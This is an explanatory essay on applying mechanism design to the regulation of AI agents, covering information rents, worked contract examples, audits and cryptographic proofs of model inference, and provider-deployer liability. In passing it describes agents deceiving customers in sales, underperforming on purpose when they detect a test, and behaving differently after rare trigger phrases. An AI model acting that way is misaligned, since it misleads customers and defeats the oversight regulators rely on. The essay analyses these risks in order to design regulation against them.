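# Incentive-compatible regulation of AI agents whose data and model parameters are private

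## How does a regulator deal with what it cannot see?

Incentive-compatible regulation is designed for parties that know more than the regulator does. Its rules make honest disclosure and compliance more beneficial to those parties than evasion, so they choose both out of self-interest. Economists worked out most of the theory in the 1970s and 1980s, and early on they applied it to monopolies whose production costs the regulator didn't know. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as calling software tools, trading, and writing and running code, as well as answering questions. The company that trains an agent's underlying model or offers it as a service is the provider, and the company that uses the agent on its own behalf is the deployer.

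In *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) survey more than 200 publications on getting AI agents to follow human values. They argue that when information is incomplete, agents may depart from ethical principles to maximise their self-interest, so regulation needs incentive-compatible mechanisms. They add that an agent's private information, unlike a person's, can consist of data or model parameters. They present this as a direction for future research and do not work out a mechanism. For worked mechanisms one has to turn to economics, where the terms are defined precisely enough to calculate with.

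### Types, mechanisms and constraints

The designer is whoever sets the rules, either a public regulator or a provider that sets rules for its own model. The regulated party's type is everything it knows or embodies that the designer cannot see, including its costs, objective and capabilities. A mechanism is a rule, announced in advance, that determines permissions, payments or penalties based on what parties report, how they score on tests or how they behave. The idea goes back to Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 described a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed beforehand turns those messages into an outcome.

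Participants can lie in their messages, so in 1972 Hurwicz added the requirement of incentive compatibility, which means that each type of participant does best by reporting truthfully and acting as the rule intends. The designer usually also needs a participation constraint, which means that the parties it wants in the market do at least as well by taking part as by staying out. A safety rule has failed if it is so expensive that every careful provider leaves, even if nobody lied under it.

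The two requirements are in tension. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper for that year's economics prize, Hurwicz proved that in a standard exchange economy no incentive-compatible mechanism that satisfies the participation constraint can reach full efficiency. An outcome is fully efficient if nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Later work got better results in some settings by relaxing incentive compatibility, so that telling the truth has to be the best policy only on average over what others might report. In general, though, a designer facing private information should still expect to give something up, and it is useful to ask how much.

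The designer faces both hidden information and hidden action. Hidden information is what the designer does not know about a party before the party acts, such as how much it would cost a provider to make its agent reliable. Hidden action is what the designer cannot observe the party doing, such as whether the provider still monitors the agent six months after approval. Economists call the resulting problems adverse selection and moral hazard, terms borrowed from insurance. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies both to systems built from several AI agents, where adverse selection becomes the problem of designing the system so that the agents reveal their capabilities, and moral hazard becomes the problem of giving them a reason to take actions that take effort but serve the designer's aims.

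A party with favourable private information can usually profit from it. If the designer does not know that compliance is cheap for a firm, the firm can claim that it is expensive and ask for better terms. The surplus the firm keeps because the designer does not know its type is called its information rent. Much of the theory is about how large this rent must be and what the designer should give up to reduce it.

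### The revelation principle

A regulator could use questionnaires, hearings, auctions, audits, appeals, or any sequence of these, so the set of possible mechanisms is enormous. The revelation principle, which several economists found independently in the 1970s, narrows the search. If a mechanism produces an outcome in equilibrium (a situation in which no participant gains by changing its behaviour alone), then a direct mechanism, which asks each party for its type, can produce the same outcome with truth-telling as an equilibrium.

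Suppose a regulator runs an elaborate licensing procedure in which firms with low compliance costs earn the most by submitting one kind of file, and firms with high costs earn the most by submitting another. The regulator then replaces the procedure with one question: are your costs low or high? It promises that a firm answering "low" will get exactly what the low-cost file would have earned, and a firm answering "high" exactly what the high-cost file would have earned. A low-cost firm could gain by answering "high" only if the high-cost file would have earned it more under the old procedure, and by assumption it would not have. So the firm tells the truth, and a high-cost firm does too for the same reason.

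Under the revelation principle, a firm still receives the profits it could have made by evasion. If the old procedure let it earn 100 by misreporting, the direct mechanism pays it the same 100 for telling the truth. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes direct mechanisms as a mathematical device. A researcher finds the best one, then translates it back into something an institution could run, so the principle is not a recommendation that real regulators replace their procedures with a single question. It is useful because the designer can search only among mechanisms that satisfy the truth-telling constraints and be sure that no mechanism outside that set does better.

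Roger Myerson extended the result to hidden actions and to mechanisms with several stages, and *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) looks for the optimal direct mechanism when the type is an AI's capability and alignment. The designer must be able to commit to its announced rule even after learning what the party reported. A regulator that asks for costs and then uses the answer to tighten the terms will not get honest answers for long. The principle also guarantees only that truth-telling is one equilibrium. There may be others with worse outcomes, and implementation theory, a separate branch of the field, looks for mechanisms with no bad equilibria.

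### A firm with unknown costs

Older work on regulation tended to assume a form of rule, such as a guaranteed return on capital, and then examine how it performed. Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, derived the best rule instead. Their regulator wants to maximize welfare, defined as a weighted sum of consumers' surplus and the firm's profit, but does not know the firm's costs. The regulator chooses a schedule that sets the price and the subsidy according to the costs the firm reports. The best schedule gives the highest expected welfare while ensuring that the firm never makes a loss and never gains by misreporting.

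According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), Laffont and Tirole (1986) let the firm lower its costs, which Baron and Myerson had taken as given, through effort that the regulator cannot observe. The regulator therefore faces hidden action as well as hidden information. In their model, the best policy is to offer a menu of contracts, each of which sets a lump sum and how any cost overrun is shared. The most efficient firm picks a fixed price and bears every overrun itself.

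In a simple example, a regulator wants a firm to put safety effort *q* into its product. The effort is worth 10*q* − *q*²/2 to the regulator, so the first unit is worth nearly 10 and each further unit a little less. Each unit costs the firm either 2 or 4, with equal probability, and only the firm knows which. The regulator pays the firm for the effort and counts every payment as a loss.

With full information, the regulator would buy effort until the value of one more unit, 10 − *q*, equalled its cost. It would buy *q* = 8 from the low-cost firm and *q* = 6 from the high-cost firm, and pay exactly their costs, 16 and 24. Its net gain would be 48 − 16 = 32 with the low-cost firm and 42 − 24 = 18 with the high-cost firm, or 25 on average.

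Suppose the regulator offers the same two contracts but cannot see the firm's costs. The low-cost firm makes no profit on the contract meant for it. If it claims to be high-cost, it delivers 6 units at a total cost of 12, collects 24 and keeps 12. Both types therefore choose the high-cost contract, and the regulator's average gain falls from 25 to 18.

The best menu under hidden costs offers *q* = 8 for a payment of 24 and *q* = 4 for a payment of 16. The firm's profit on each contract is the payment minus the cost of the effort:

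| Contract | Profit if unit cost is 2 | Profit if unit cost is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| *q* = 8 for 24 | 24 − 16 = 8 | 24 − 32 = −8 |
| *q* = 4 for 16 | 16 − 8 = 8 | 16 − 16 = 0 |

The high-cost firm would lose 8 on the larger contract, so it takes the smaller one and breaks even. The low-cost firm earns 8 on either, so it has no reason to lie, and an extra penny on the larger contract would break the tie. The incentive and participation constraints hold for both firms. The low-cost firm's profit of 8 is its information rent.

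The regulator buys only 4 units of effort from the high-cost firm. With full information it would buy 6, because the fifth and sixth units are worth more than they cost. It buys less to reduce the rent it must leave a low-cost firm. A low-cost firm that poses as high-cost saves 2 on every unit in the high-cost contract, so the regulator has to leave it a rent of 2 × *q*, where *q* is the effort in that contract. Keeping *q* at 6 would mean a rent of 12 and a payment of 28 to the low-cost firm, and the regulator would gain 19 on average. Cutting *q* by a unit reduces the rent by 2 if the firm turns out to be low-cost, and sacrifices 6 − *q* of net value if it turns out to be high-cost. With even odds, the two effects balance at *q* = 4, where the regulator gains 20 on average. Of the 5 it loses compared with full information, 4 goes to the firm as expected rent and 1 is the expected net value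 of the effort it doesn't buy.

If the firm is low-cost with probability *p*, the same calculation gives the high-cost firm an effort of 6 − 2*p*/(1 − *p*), which falls as *p* rises. At *p* = ¾ it reaches zero, and the regulator prefers to shut the high-cost firm out altogether. If the regulator valued a pound of the firm's profit as highly as a pound of its own, the rent would be a harmless transfer and the regulator would go back to efforts of 8 and 6. The cut in effort therefore comes from the regulator's dislike of paying the rent that hidden information creates.

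Such a menu requires the regulator to know the range of costs and their probabilities, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences acknowledges as a standard objection to the Laffont–Tirole scheme. The Academy's replies are fairly encouraging for ordinary utilities. Engineering models can narrow the range of costs. Rogerson (2003) showed that, under particular assumptions about the manager's preferences and the spread of types, a menu of two contracts captures at least three quarters of the full scheme's surplus, and some American regulators have offered firms roughly this kind of choice. An AI regulator would need a comparable estimate of what safety effort costs different providers.

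The regulator would also need a means of payment, but regulators of firms that sell directly to consumers rarely have the legal power to subsidise or tax them. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) reworks Baron and Myerson's problem without payments and gives conditions under which a simple price cap is the best rule, though the cap may still exclude the firms with the highest costs. For AI agents, the natural substitute for money is permission, such as wider access to tools or customers.

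The assumption I would worry about most is that the regulator can see *q*. (For a cost-cutting firm whose quality nobody can verify, the theory's advice changes.)

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that when customers cannot judge quality before buying, a fixed-price contract tempts an impatient manager to save money by lowering quality, so a regulator who cares about quality should reimburse more of the firm's costs. When customers can judge quality in advance, sales volume reveals it, and the regulator can reward sales. An AI agent's honesty towards customers belongs with the first, harder case, because a customer whom the agent has deceived may never find out.

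### Three ways to write a principle into a mechanism

An ethical principle can enter these calculations only once someone gives it a mathematical form. To apply "do not deceive customers" to an agent that sells phone contracts for a retailer, for example, the designer can include the principle in its own objective, turn it into a requirement on measurable outcomes, or prohibit an action. This choice determines what can override the principle.

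The designer can include deception in its objective as a penalty. It then maximises the value of the service, minus payments, minus some amount *h* for each customer the agent deceives. This handles degrees of deception well, because a small exaggeration can carry a smaller penalty than a false price. But other benefits can outweigh the penalty. If *h* is 50 and a misleading sales pitch creates 60 of other value per deceived customer, the designer does better by allowing the pitch. Rents can also lead the regulator to tolerate deception. If *q* in the example is effort to prevent deception, the regulator knowingly accepts 4 units from the high-cost firm, when it would have required 6 under full information. That firm's customers face more deception so that the regulator can pay a different firm less.

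A requirement on measurable outcomes rules out that trade. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) defines a requirement as a function that takes the probabilities of the results a provider's system would produce on the regulator's test and returns pass or fail. Often it is a threshold on a metric, which for the phone retailer might be that more than 99.9 per cent of conversations contain no false statement about price or terms. The regulator can test this without seeing the model's parameters. That matters to Singh and colleagues because they think rules about unobservable internals cannot be enforced.

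In the two-cost example, a threshold of 6 units for every firm raises the low-cost firm's rent from 8 to 12 and lowers the regulator's average gain from 20 to 19. If the regulator cannot pay firms, a high-cost firm stays only if its sales bring in at least 24, enough to cover its effort. A threshold also gives a provider no reason to improve once it has passed, and it applies only to what the metric measures. An agent that never misstates a price could pass comfortably while steering elderly customers towards plans they do not need.

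A prohibition removes actions from the list of things the agent may do. The retailer might install software that blocks any quoted price that differs from its price database. The block then applies whatever the agent's payment or sales target, and nobody has to estimate *h* or wait for test results. Deception is hard to ban directly because it means producing a false belief in somebody's mind, and the same sentence can deceive one customer and inform another. The designer therefore has to ban a proxy, such as quoting a wrong price, and the agent can still make true but misleading statements.

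It also matters whether the prohibition makes the action impossible or only forbids it. Zeng and colleagues describe agent profiles that list an agent's goals, preferences and prohibited actions, which developers typically implement through prompt templates and behavioural constraint rules. An agent can still take an action that its prompt forbids, whereas a filter outside the model can block it. But if the deployer can switch the filter off unseen, the regulator faces a hidden action again, and needs a reward or penalty that makes leaving it on the better choice for the deployer.

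## What is hidden when the regulated party is an AI agent, and what can be checked?

A deployer that secretly switches off a filter hides an action. The regulator also lacks information that existed before the agent acted. For the agent that sells phone contracts, this information is in several places.

Training data is the text, code and recorded behaviour from which the agent learned, and the provider holds it. A regulator might want to see it to check whether the provider had the right to use it, or whether it contains the regulator's own test questions. But even with a complete copy, the regulator could not tell how the agent treats customers.

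Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A mid-sized language model has about 32 billion of them, which fill a file of about 64 gigabytes at the usual precision. Anyone with the file can read every value, but, as *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* points out, the values jointly implement algorithms that are hard to reverse-engineer.

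In each conversation the agent also works from a context, which includes the retailer's standing instructions, the customer's messages and the results from the price database. It may write pages of reasoning before it answers. The retailer supplies some of this text and the provider's software generates the rest, so it might be that neither has the whole record, and the text is lost unless somebody logs it. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that when a provider keeps its weights secret, its clients cannot verify which hidden prompt it used or how much reasoning it let the model do. The agent's own account of its reasoning is a poor substitute for a log, because it is typically an explanation produced afterwards.

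The agent's objective and capabilities are hidden in a different way, because nobody has written them down. They result from the parameters and context together. For example, an agent may push the more expensive plan when a customer is in a hurry, even though no entry in its parameter file contains that rule. A regulator that wants to prevent deception cares most about the objective and capabilities, and the provider often has to discover them by experiment, just as the regulator would.

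### Does private data need different mathematics?

Zeng and colleagues make their claim about private data and parameters in one sentence of their survey. They base their call for "different mathematical modeling" on a separate observation, that people may hide the truth out of emotion or for gain, whereas agents use algorithms to compute their best strategies. They suggest borrowing from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards for its behaviour.

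That observation seems to me to support the opposite conclusion. Baron and Myerson's monopolist has no emotions and computes whichever report earns it the most, as the incentive constraints in the two-cost example assume. An agent that really did compute optimal strategies would fit the existing theory better than a person does.

Existing theory also covers private data. An economist can treat a drug company's private trial results or a chemical firm's secret formula as the company's type. The revelation principle holds whether the type is a single cost or a list of 32 billion numbers.

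The length of the list does matter when the designer has to calculate the best rule. If firms differ only in cost, the designer can put them in order and usually has to check only that no firm wants to pose as its neighbour. If agents instead differ in ten yes-or-no properties, there are 1,024 types with no natural order, and 1,047,552 ways for one type to pose as another. Nobody could write out the corresponding list for billions of parameters.

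Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a provider's type as its evidence distribution, meaning the probabilities of test results, which are also what their requirements apply to. If each test conversation ends in a pass or a fail, the type is a single number, the pass rate, however many parameters the agent has. Ordinary mechanism design then applies, but the regulator has to treat two agents with the same pass rate as identical, even if one behaves terribly in situations the test leaves out.

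So private data and parameters do not by themselves require new mathematics. The harder problems for the standard model are that a provider may not know its agent's type and can change that type after the test.

### How an agent differs from a firm

| | Person or firm | AI agent | Consequence for the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Nobody can duplicate a salesman | The provider can run thousands of copies | Helps with testing, but every copy has the same faults |
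| Re-running | A witness remembers the first interview | A fresh copy has no memory of the last test | Helps, if the software gives repeatable results |
| Inspection | Inspectors can read accounts, not thoughts | Insiders can read every parameter | Helps less than it seems, because the values are hard to interpret |
| Retraining | Habits and production methods change slowly | The provider can alter the agent overnight | Allows repairs, but test results go out of date |
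| Size of the type | Often a few costs or skills | Billions of parameters, plus the context | Hurts |
| Self-knowledge | A firm usually knows its costs roughly | The provider may not know what the agent can do | Hurts, because an honest report can be wrong |

The clearest gain for a regulator is that AI agents can be copied. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats easy duplication as a basic fact about software agents. A regulator can run a thousand copies through the same complaint call, then change one word and run another thousand.

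Repeating a conversation exactly is harder. In *Sable*, which presents a system for proving what a language model computed, Solberg (2026) explains that the results of ordinary floating-point arithmetic vary with the software routine, the number of requests processed together and the order of the additions. If this changes one word the model chooses, every later word is affected. If a regulator replays a logged conversation and gets a different answer, that therefore does not prove the provider lied, unless the provider had agreed to run the model in a fixed arithmetic.

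The provider's ignorance is a bigger problem for the theory. A monopolist knows its costs, so a regulator can learn them by making honest reporting the monopolist's best option. But a provider that has never looked for deception in its agent can honestly report that it knows of none. If the rule penalises known defects, the provider is better off not looking, so the regulator also needs a rule that rewards looking for them.

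AI agents may, however, make private information easier to prove. In the standard model, a report comes with no proof. Hammond and colleagues cite DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), who argue that AI systems might be able to disclose private information on agreed conditions more easily, partly because they consist of machine-readable code and because cryptography and interpretability tools can back up what they disclose.

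Providers have more reason to disclose facts about their agents when they can prove them. Suppose that three providers have agents that deceive one, two and three customers per thousand, and that each can prove its rate. The best provider does so. Customers then assume that the two silent providers average 2.5, so the one with a rate of two gains by proving it as well, and customers can infer the last provider's rate from its silence. Economists call this unravelling. It fails if the providers don't know their own rates, or if a proof costs so much that a good provider might stay silent to save money.

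In the two-cost example, suppose the regulator could demand proof that a unit of effort costs 4 before offering the high-cost contract. A low-cost firm could then no longer pose as high-cost, and the regulator's average gain would rise from 20 back to 25. Proof is therefore worth up to 5 per firm to this regulator, and if it costs more than that, the regulator is better off paying the rent.

### Testing from outside and looking inside

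In a black-box test, the regulator sends prompts and gets replies. Suppose the retailer's agent is allowed to make a false statement about price in at most one conversation in a thousand. The probability that an agent exactly at that limit makes no false statement in *n* independent conversations is 0.999^*n*, which falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 2,995. So about 3,000 conversations without a false statement give the regulator reasonable confidence that the agent is within the limit. But a compliant agent that errs once in 2,000 conversations would pass this test only 22 per cent of the time. The regulator has to test far more or turn away some compliant providers.

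Critics of black-box testing tend to underrate one advantage, which is that a regulator who queries the agent as an ordinary customer tests whatever customers get, including the retailer's instructions and any filter. Singh and colleagues allow for a service that routes each query to one of several models, and anonymous queries test the router too. Black-box testing does not prove how the agent behaves in conversations unlike the test, for instance after a rare phrase that triggers different behaviour. An agent may also underperform on purpose if it can tell that it is being tested.

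*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors also need the model's parameters and development records. With the parameters, an auditor can calculate how small changes to a prompt would shift the output and use this to search for damaging prompts. The auditor can also retrain a copy to see what the model can do. From the records, the auditor may learn where the data came from and which problems the provider had already found.

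When a provider objects that its data and model parameters are secret, the usual answer is a confidential audit. The provider lets a few auditors inspect the files, on its own machines or in a secured room, and the auditors publish a verdict without the evidence. This requires skilled staff and legal negotiation, and the risk of leaks grows with every person given access. Outsiders have to trust the verdict, and the audit doesn't establish that the provider later serves customers with the same model the auditors inspected. Singh and colleagues add that trade-secret protections often block such access.

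In later work, Singh and colleagues accept black-box access and ask which requirements a regulator can still enforce, while cryptographers have looked for ways to prove facts about parameters without revealing them. The cryptographers' results weaken Singh and colleagues' premise that rules about hidden internals are unenforceable, because a regulator can enforce a rule such as "serve the registered weights" without seeing them if somebody pays for the proofs.

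### Proving something about a secret file

Such a proof starts with a commitment, a short fingerprint of the whole file. One common method cuts the file into blocks and puts each through a hash function, which turns any input into a short and practically unique string. It then hashes these strings in pairs, and repeats this until one string is left, which the provider publishes. If the provider later changes even one weight, the file no longer matches the published string. The provider can also reveal the values at chosen positions and prove that they belong to the original file, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review of proof systems. A commitment alone doesn't show that a model is good, since a provider can commit to a bad one.

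The provider can then use a zero-knowledge proof to convince a verifier of a statement about the committed file, such as "these weights turn this prompt into this reply", without revealing the weights. The provider computes the proof from the weights, the prompt and every intermediate value of the calculation, and anyone can check the proof against the published string.

A verifier can check billions of multiplications without repeating them. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a product is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol checks a sum of 2^*n* terms in *n* rounds. In each round, the prover sends a polynomial of low degree *d* that summarises the terms still to be checked, and the verifier replies with a random number from a finite field *F*, a finite set of numbers in which arithmetic is exact.

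A prover with a false total has to send a false polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so the prover escapes detection in a round only if the random number is one of those points, which has a probability of at most *d*/|*F*|. Over all *n* rounds, the chance that a false sum is accepted is at most *nd*/|*F*|. A sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. With *d* = 3 and a field of about 2^124 numbers, the size Solberg uses for these checks, the chance is below 2^−117. For steps other than multiplication, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table of correct answers.

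Trusted hardware is a faster route. The chip holds a secret key from its manufacturer, takes a fingerprint of the code and weights it loads, and signs a statement of what it ran. The provider can run the model at close to normal speed, but, as Xia and colleagues point out, everybody else has to trust the chip vendor and the design of the protected area. Anyone who extracted the key could forge a statement for any model. Signatures also cover only the machines that produce them, and they do not show whether the model is safe.

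Other methods need less computation but give weaker assurance. Independent parties can re-run the calculation and take disputes to a referee. This works if at least one of the parties is honest, but they need the model's weights. A verifier that has the model can compare statistical fingerprints of its internal values, which makes substitution unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

### What the proofs cost

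The easiest statement to prove is that a committed model produced a given output. Statements about training are harder to prove because training involves much more calculation. *ZKBoost* (2026), which deals with a method for building decision trees, defines a proof of training as sound if whoever produces it must know a dataset from which the declared algorithm yields the model. Such a proof does not show that the data was lawful or accurate.

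*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a more flexible arrangement called ZkAudit. The provider commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later request the result of any calculation on the dataset and weights, with a proof that the provider did it correctly. A regulator could use this to find out whether its test questions were in the training data. *ZKPROV* (2025) links an answer to a dataset that an authority has approved, again without showing the data.

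Proving a result takes less computation than proving the process behind it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how a finished model performs on inputs that an auditor chooses, so the computation needed does not depend on how long training took. *Certified but Private* (2026) attempts the more ambitious task of proving that a network has a guaranteed property without revealing the network.

| What the proof establishes | Model | Time to prove | Source |
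|---|---|---|---|
| The output of one pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 803 s (zkLLM) | Xia and colleagues |
| A prompt and its whole reply, 4,096 tokens | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 s | Solberg |
| The main calculations on one 512-token test input | 13 billion parameters | 131 s | *zkLLMPoT* |
| One step of fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 s (VeriLoRA) | Xia and colleagues |
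| A guaranteed property of a network | Three layers of 20 neurons | 45 s | *Certified but Private* |

A token is a word or part of a word, and fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. The language-model figures all come from a single graphics processor. Xia and colleagues warn that the times are not directly comparable because researchers measured such systems on different hardware and at different security levels.

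A proof about one conversation with a useful model takes minutes or less. A fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as long to prove as to carry out. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs, at 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, but even at the lower figure, proving 10,000 steps would take almost two days. Guarantees about a network's behaviour, which a regulator would value most, exist for networks that recognise handwritten digits.

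Solberg's system takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a calculation as to perform it, at a cost of about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. The proof is 134.8 MiB, and an ordinary processor core checks it in 19 seconds. Each proof reveals a small random sample of the encoded weights, so the system is not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that anyone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct the whole model, so he recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

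Other systems keep the weights hidden. Solberg describes FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic. It handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion, and produces a proof of about 18.8 MB. By default it checks only one output token, and it does not check the random choices a model normally makes when picking words. Song, an independent researcher, claims to have a method that hides weights, prompts and reasoning without changing how a provider serves its model, and that produces proofs a processor can check in about 10 milliseconds.

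Proving takes much less time when the regulator can accept weaker evidence. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388.3 seconds per proof for zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model. The lighter protocol it proposes commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, and the prover then reveals only the values along a path through the network. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB, partly because it must include the weights on that path.

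### A provider proves its test score

Suppose the phone retailer's provider registers a fingerprint of its weights with the regulator. The regulator picks 2,995 test prompts after the registration, so the provider cannot train on them. It sends each prompt with a random number that fixes the model's random choices, so the provider cannot generate twenty replies and submit the best. The provider returns the replies with proofs, and the regulator reads the replies and finds no false price.

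At Solberg's speed and 4,096 tokens per item, one graphics processor would need a little over three days to produce the proofs, at a cost of about $190. That is trivial for a licensing exam. If the weights are secret, the provider has a better reason to object than time or cost, because by my calculation the proofs would reveal about a tenth of the encoded weights to the regulator.

The regulator now knows that the registered weights produced these replies, but not that the same weights answer customers. Qu, Sun and colleagues point out in *zkGPT* that providers may run smaller models to reduce costs, and the exam does not prevent this provider from doing so afterwards. To rule that out, the provider would have to prove that the registered weights produced every reply, which would multiply its computing bill by more than forty.

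To reduce the computing required, the regulator could check a random sample of replies. Customers would keep their prompts and replies, and the regulator would later demand proofs for one reply in a thousand. This would add only 4 to 5 per cent to the provider's computing. A provider that served a different model could not produce a valid proof for a reply unless the registered model would have given the same reply. If substituting a model saves the provider one cent per reply, a penalty of more than $10 for each failed check would make substitution unprofitable.

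The scheme depends on the provider serving exactly the version its proofs cover. Solberg's system replaces the model's original arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, and on a standard text the most likely next token matches the original model's at only 86.3 per cent of positions. On two other models, the whole-number version stays within 1.6 points of the original on a broad knowledge test, so the loss may be tolerable. But if the provider keeps serving the original, the proof does not cover what it serves, even though both versions' weights came from the same file.

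An honest provider can also fail to produce a proof, because the whole-number calculation is undefined when an intermediate value gets too large. Anyone can confirm such a failure if the weights are public, but when they are secret the regulator can't tell it from a provider's refusal to prove a substituted reply. The regulator therefore has to penalise some honest failures or tolerate some refusals.

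Solberg's verifier also needs the full sequence of tokens, including the retailer's instructions, and rejects a proof if the beginning is hidden. A retailer may not want to publish its instructions. If the regulator lets it keep them secret, one of them could be "do not mention the cancellation fee", and the proof would still be valid. The regulator would have to make the retailer commit to its instructions as well, and run the exam with those instructions in place. It would also have to check the price database separately, because an agent can do the calculation correctly and still repeat a wrong price from it.

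None of this helps if the exam measures the wrong thing. The regulator wanted an agent that does not deceive, but it counted false statements about price. If none of the 2,995 test customers asks about leaving early, an agent that mentions the exit fee only when asked will pass, and all the proofs will be valid. Asking for a guarantee instead of a sample, as *Certified but Private* might suggest, would require a mathematical definition of deception, and nobody has one.

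## Whose self-interest is being regulated, and do AI agents respond to incentives?

An AI agent that mentions an exit fee only when a customer asks makes money for someone. A penalty stops this only if it falls on a party that both cares about the loss and can change the agent's behavior, but the party that cares may not be the one that controls the agent.

A chain runs from the regulator through the provider and the deployer, here the phone retailer, to the model. The retailer writes the agent's instructions, and the model produces the sentences that customers read.

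| Link | Gain from a misleading sale | What it can change | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Usage fees, and a client that renews | Training, and filters built into the service | Fines, clients, permission to sell |
| Deployer | The profit on the phone contract | Instructions, its own filters, its choice of provider | Fines, customers, reputation |
| Model | No money, though later training may reinforce the pitch | The wording of each reply | Access to tools or customers, if that matters to it at all |

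Suppose the agent holds 100,000 sales conversations a year. In 1,000 of them, it wins a sale by making a false statement about price. These sales are worth $80 each to the retailer, or $80,000 in total. The provider charges 50 cents per conversation, so it collects $50,000 whether or not the statements are true. Retraining the agent to stop would cost the provider $30,000 a year, and the provider has no reason to do it.

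If the regulator catches one false statement in twenty and fines the retailer $2,000 each time, the expected fine is $100 per deceived customer, and the misleading sales cost the retailer $20,000 a year more than they bring in. The retailer would pay up to $20,000 to stop them, but the repair costs $30,000, and the retailer cannot retrain a model it does not own. If ten retailers use the same agent and split the cost, the repair would cost each of them $3,000 and save each $20,000, but every retailer would still prefer to let the other nine pay.

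If the regulator fines the provider instead, the provider faces $100,000 a year in expected fines over this one retailer's sales, so it retrains the agent. But the retailer still earns $80 on every misleading sale and now risks nothing, so it has a reason to bring some of those sales back with an instruction such as "do not mention the cancellation fee". Both firms therefore need to face a penalty, either through the law or the contract between them.

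### A contract that pays for alignment

Yoo and Giannetti model such a contract in *Ethical AI Systems and Shared Accountability*, a 2024 workshop paper from the University of Pisa. A user (the retailer in the phone example) pays a developer (the provider) to build an AI system with either high or low ethical alignment. High alignment takes more effort. The user sees only the system's benefit, which depends partly on luck. The benefit is at least as likely to exceed any given amount under high alignment as under low alignment.

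If alignment were visible to the user, the user would write the required level into the contract and pay the developer a fixed fee that covered the effort and whatever the developer could earn elsewhere. A fixed fee fails when alignment is hidden, because the developer can skip the effort and still be paid.

Yoo and Giannetti show that the user can get round this at no cost if the developer is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average profit. The developer keeps the whole benefit and pays the user a fixed price α. Its expected profit is then

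E[benefit | effort] − cost of effort − α.

Since α is the same for both levels of effort, the developer chooses the level with the larger expected benefit minus cost, which is also the level the user would have specified. The user sets α so that the developer earns just what it could earn elsewhere. The user keeps the rest, as would have happened if alignment had been visible.

For example, suppose the yearly benefit is either $100,000 or $20,000. The higher benefit is 80 per cent likely with high alignment and 40 per cent likely with low alignment, so the expected benefits are $84,000 and $52,000. High alignment costs the developer $20,000 in effort, low alignment costs nothing, and the developer could earn $16,000 elsewhere. A user that could see the alignment level would pay $36,000 for high alignment and keep $48,000 on average. A user that cannot see it still gets $48,000 by setting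 α at that amount. The developer then expects $16,000 from high alignment ($84,000 − $20,000 − $48,000) and $4,000 from low alignment ($52,000 − $48,000), so it builds the well-aligned system.

In a bad year, though, this developer spends $20,000 on effort, receives $20,000 and owes $48,000. A large provider can average out such losses across hundreds of contracts, but a start-up with three clients may not survive one bad year.

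Yoo and Giannetti prove that when alignment is visible and the developer dislikes risk, the only optimal payment is a fixed fee, which fully insures the developer. When alignment is hidden, the fee has to vary with the benefit to motivate effort, so it can no longer fully insure the developer. They conclude that welfare falls, but they don't derive the best contract.

A small extension of the example gives an idea of the loss. Let the developer value a fee at the square root of its amount in thousands of dollars, so that each further thousand is worth less to it than the one before. Effort costs it 2 on this scale, and its outside option is worth 4. A fixed fee of $36,000 would still pay for visible high alignment, since √36 − 2 = 4. With hidden alignment, the cheapest contract that works pays $49,000 after a good result and $4,000 after a bad one:

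- High alignment is worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 − 2 = 4 to the developer.
- Low alignment is worth 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 2 = 4, so the developer gains nothing by saving the effort.

The average fee is $40,000. The user pays $4,000 more a year because alignment is hidden, but this only compensates the developer for the risk and leaves it no better off. High alignment now costs the user $24,000 more than low alignment, up from $20,000 when alignment was visible. A user that expects to gain $22,000 from high alignment would have bought it then, but no longer does.

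The model assumes that alignment benefits whoever is paying. Without a fine, alignment would hurt the phone retailer, because misleading sales add to its profit. A contract that passed those profits to the provider would reward it for building a more deceptive agent. With the $2,000 fine, each misleading sale lowers the retailer's profit by $20 on average, and the same contract passes that loss to the provider. A provider with ten such contracts would gain $200,000 a year from a $30,000 repair.

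### How a sales target gets into a model

A provider that earns more when its agent sells more will train the agent to sell. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what else such training changes. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each write pairs of sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Another model, playing 20 different customers, chose between the two pitches and commented on them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the models on the winning pitches. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments. They repeated the procedure with campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories.

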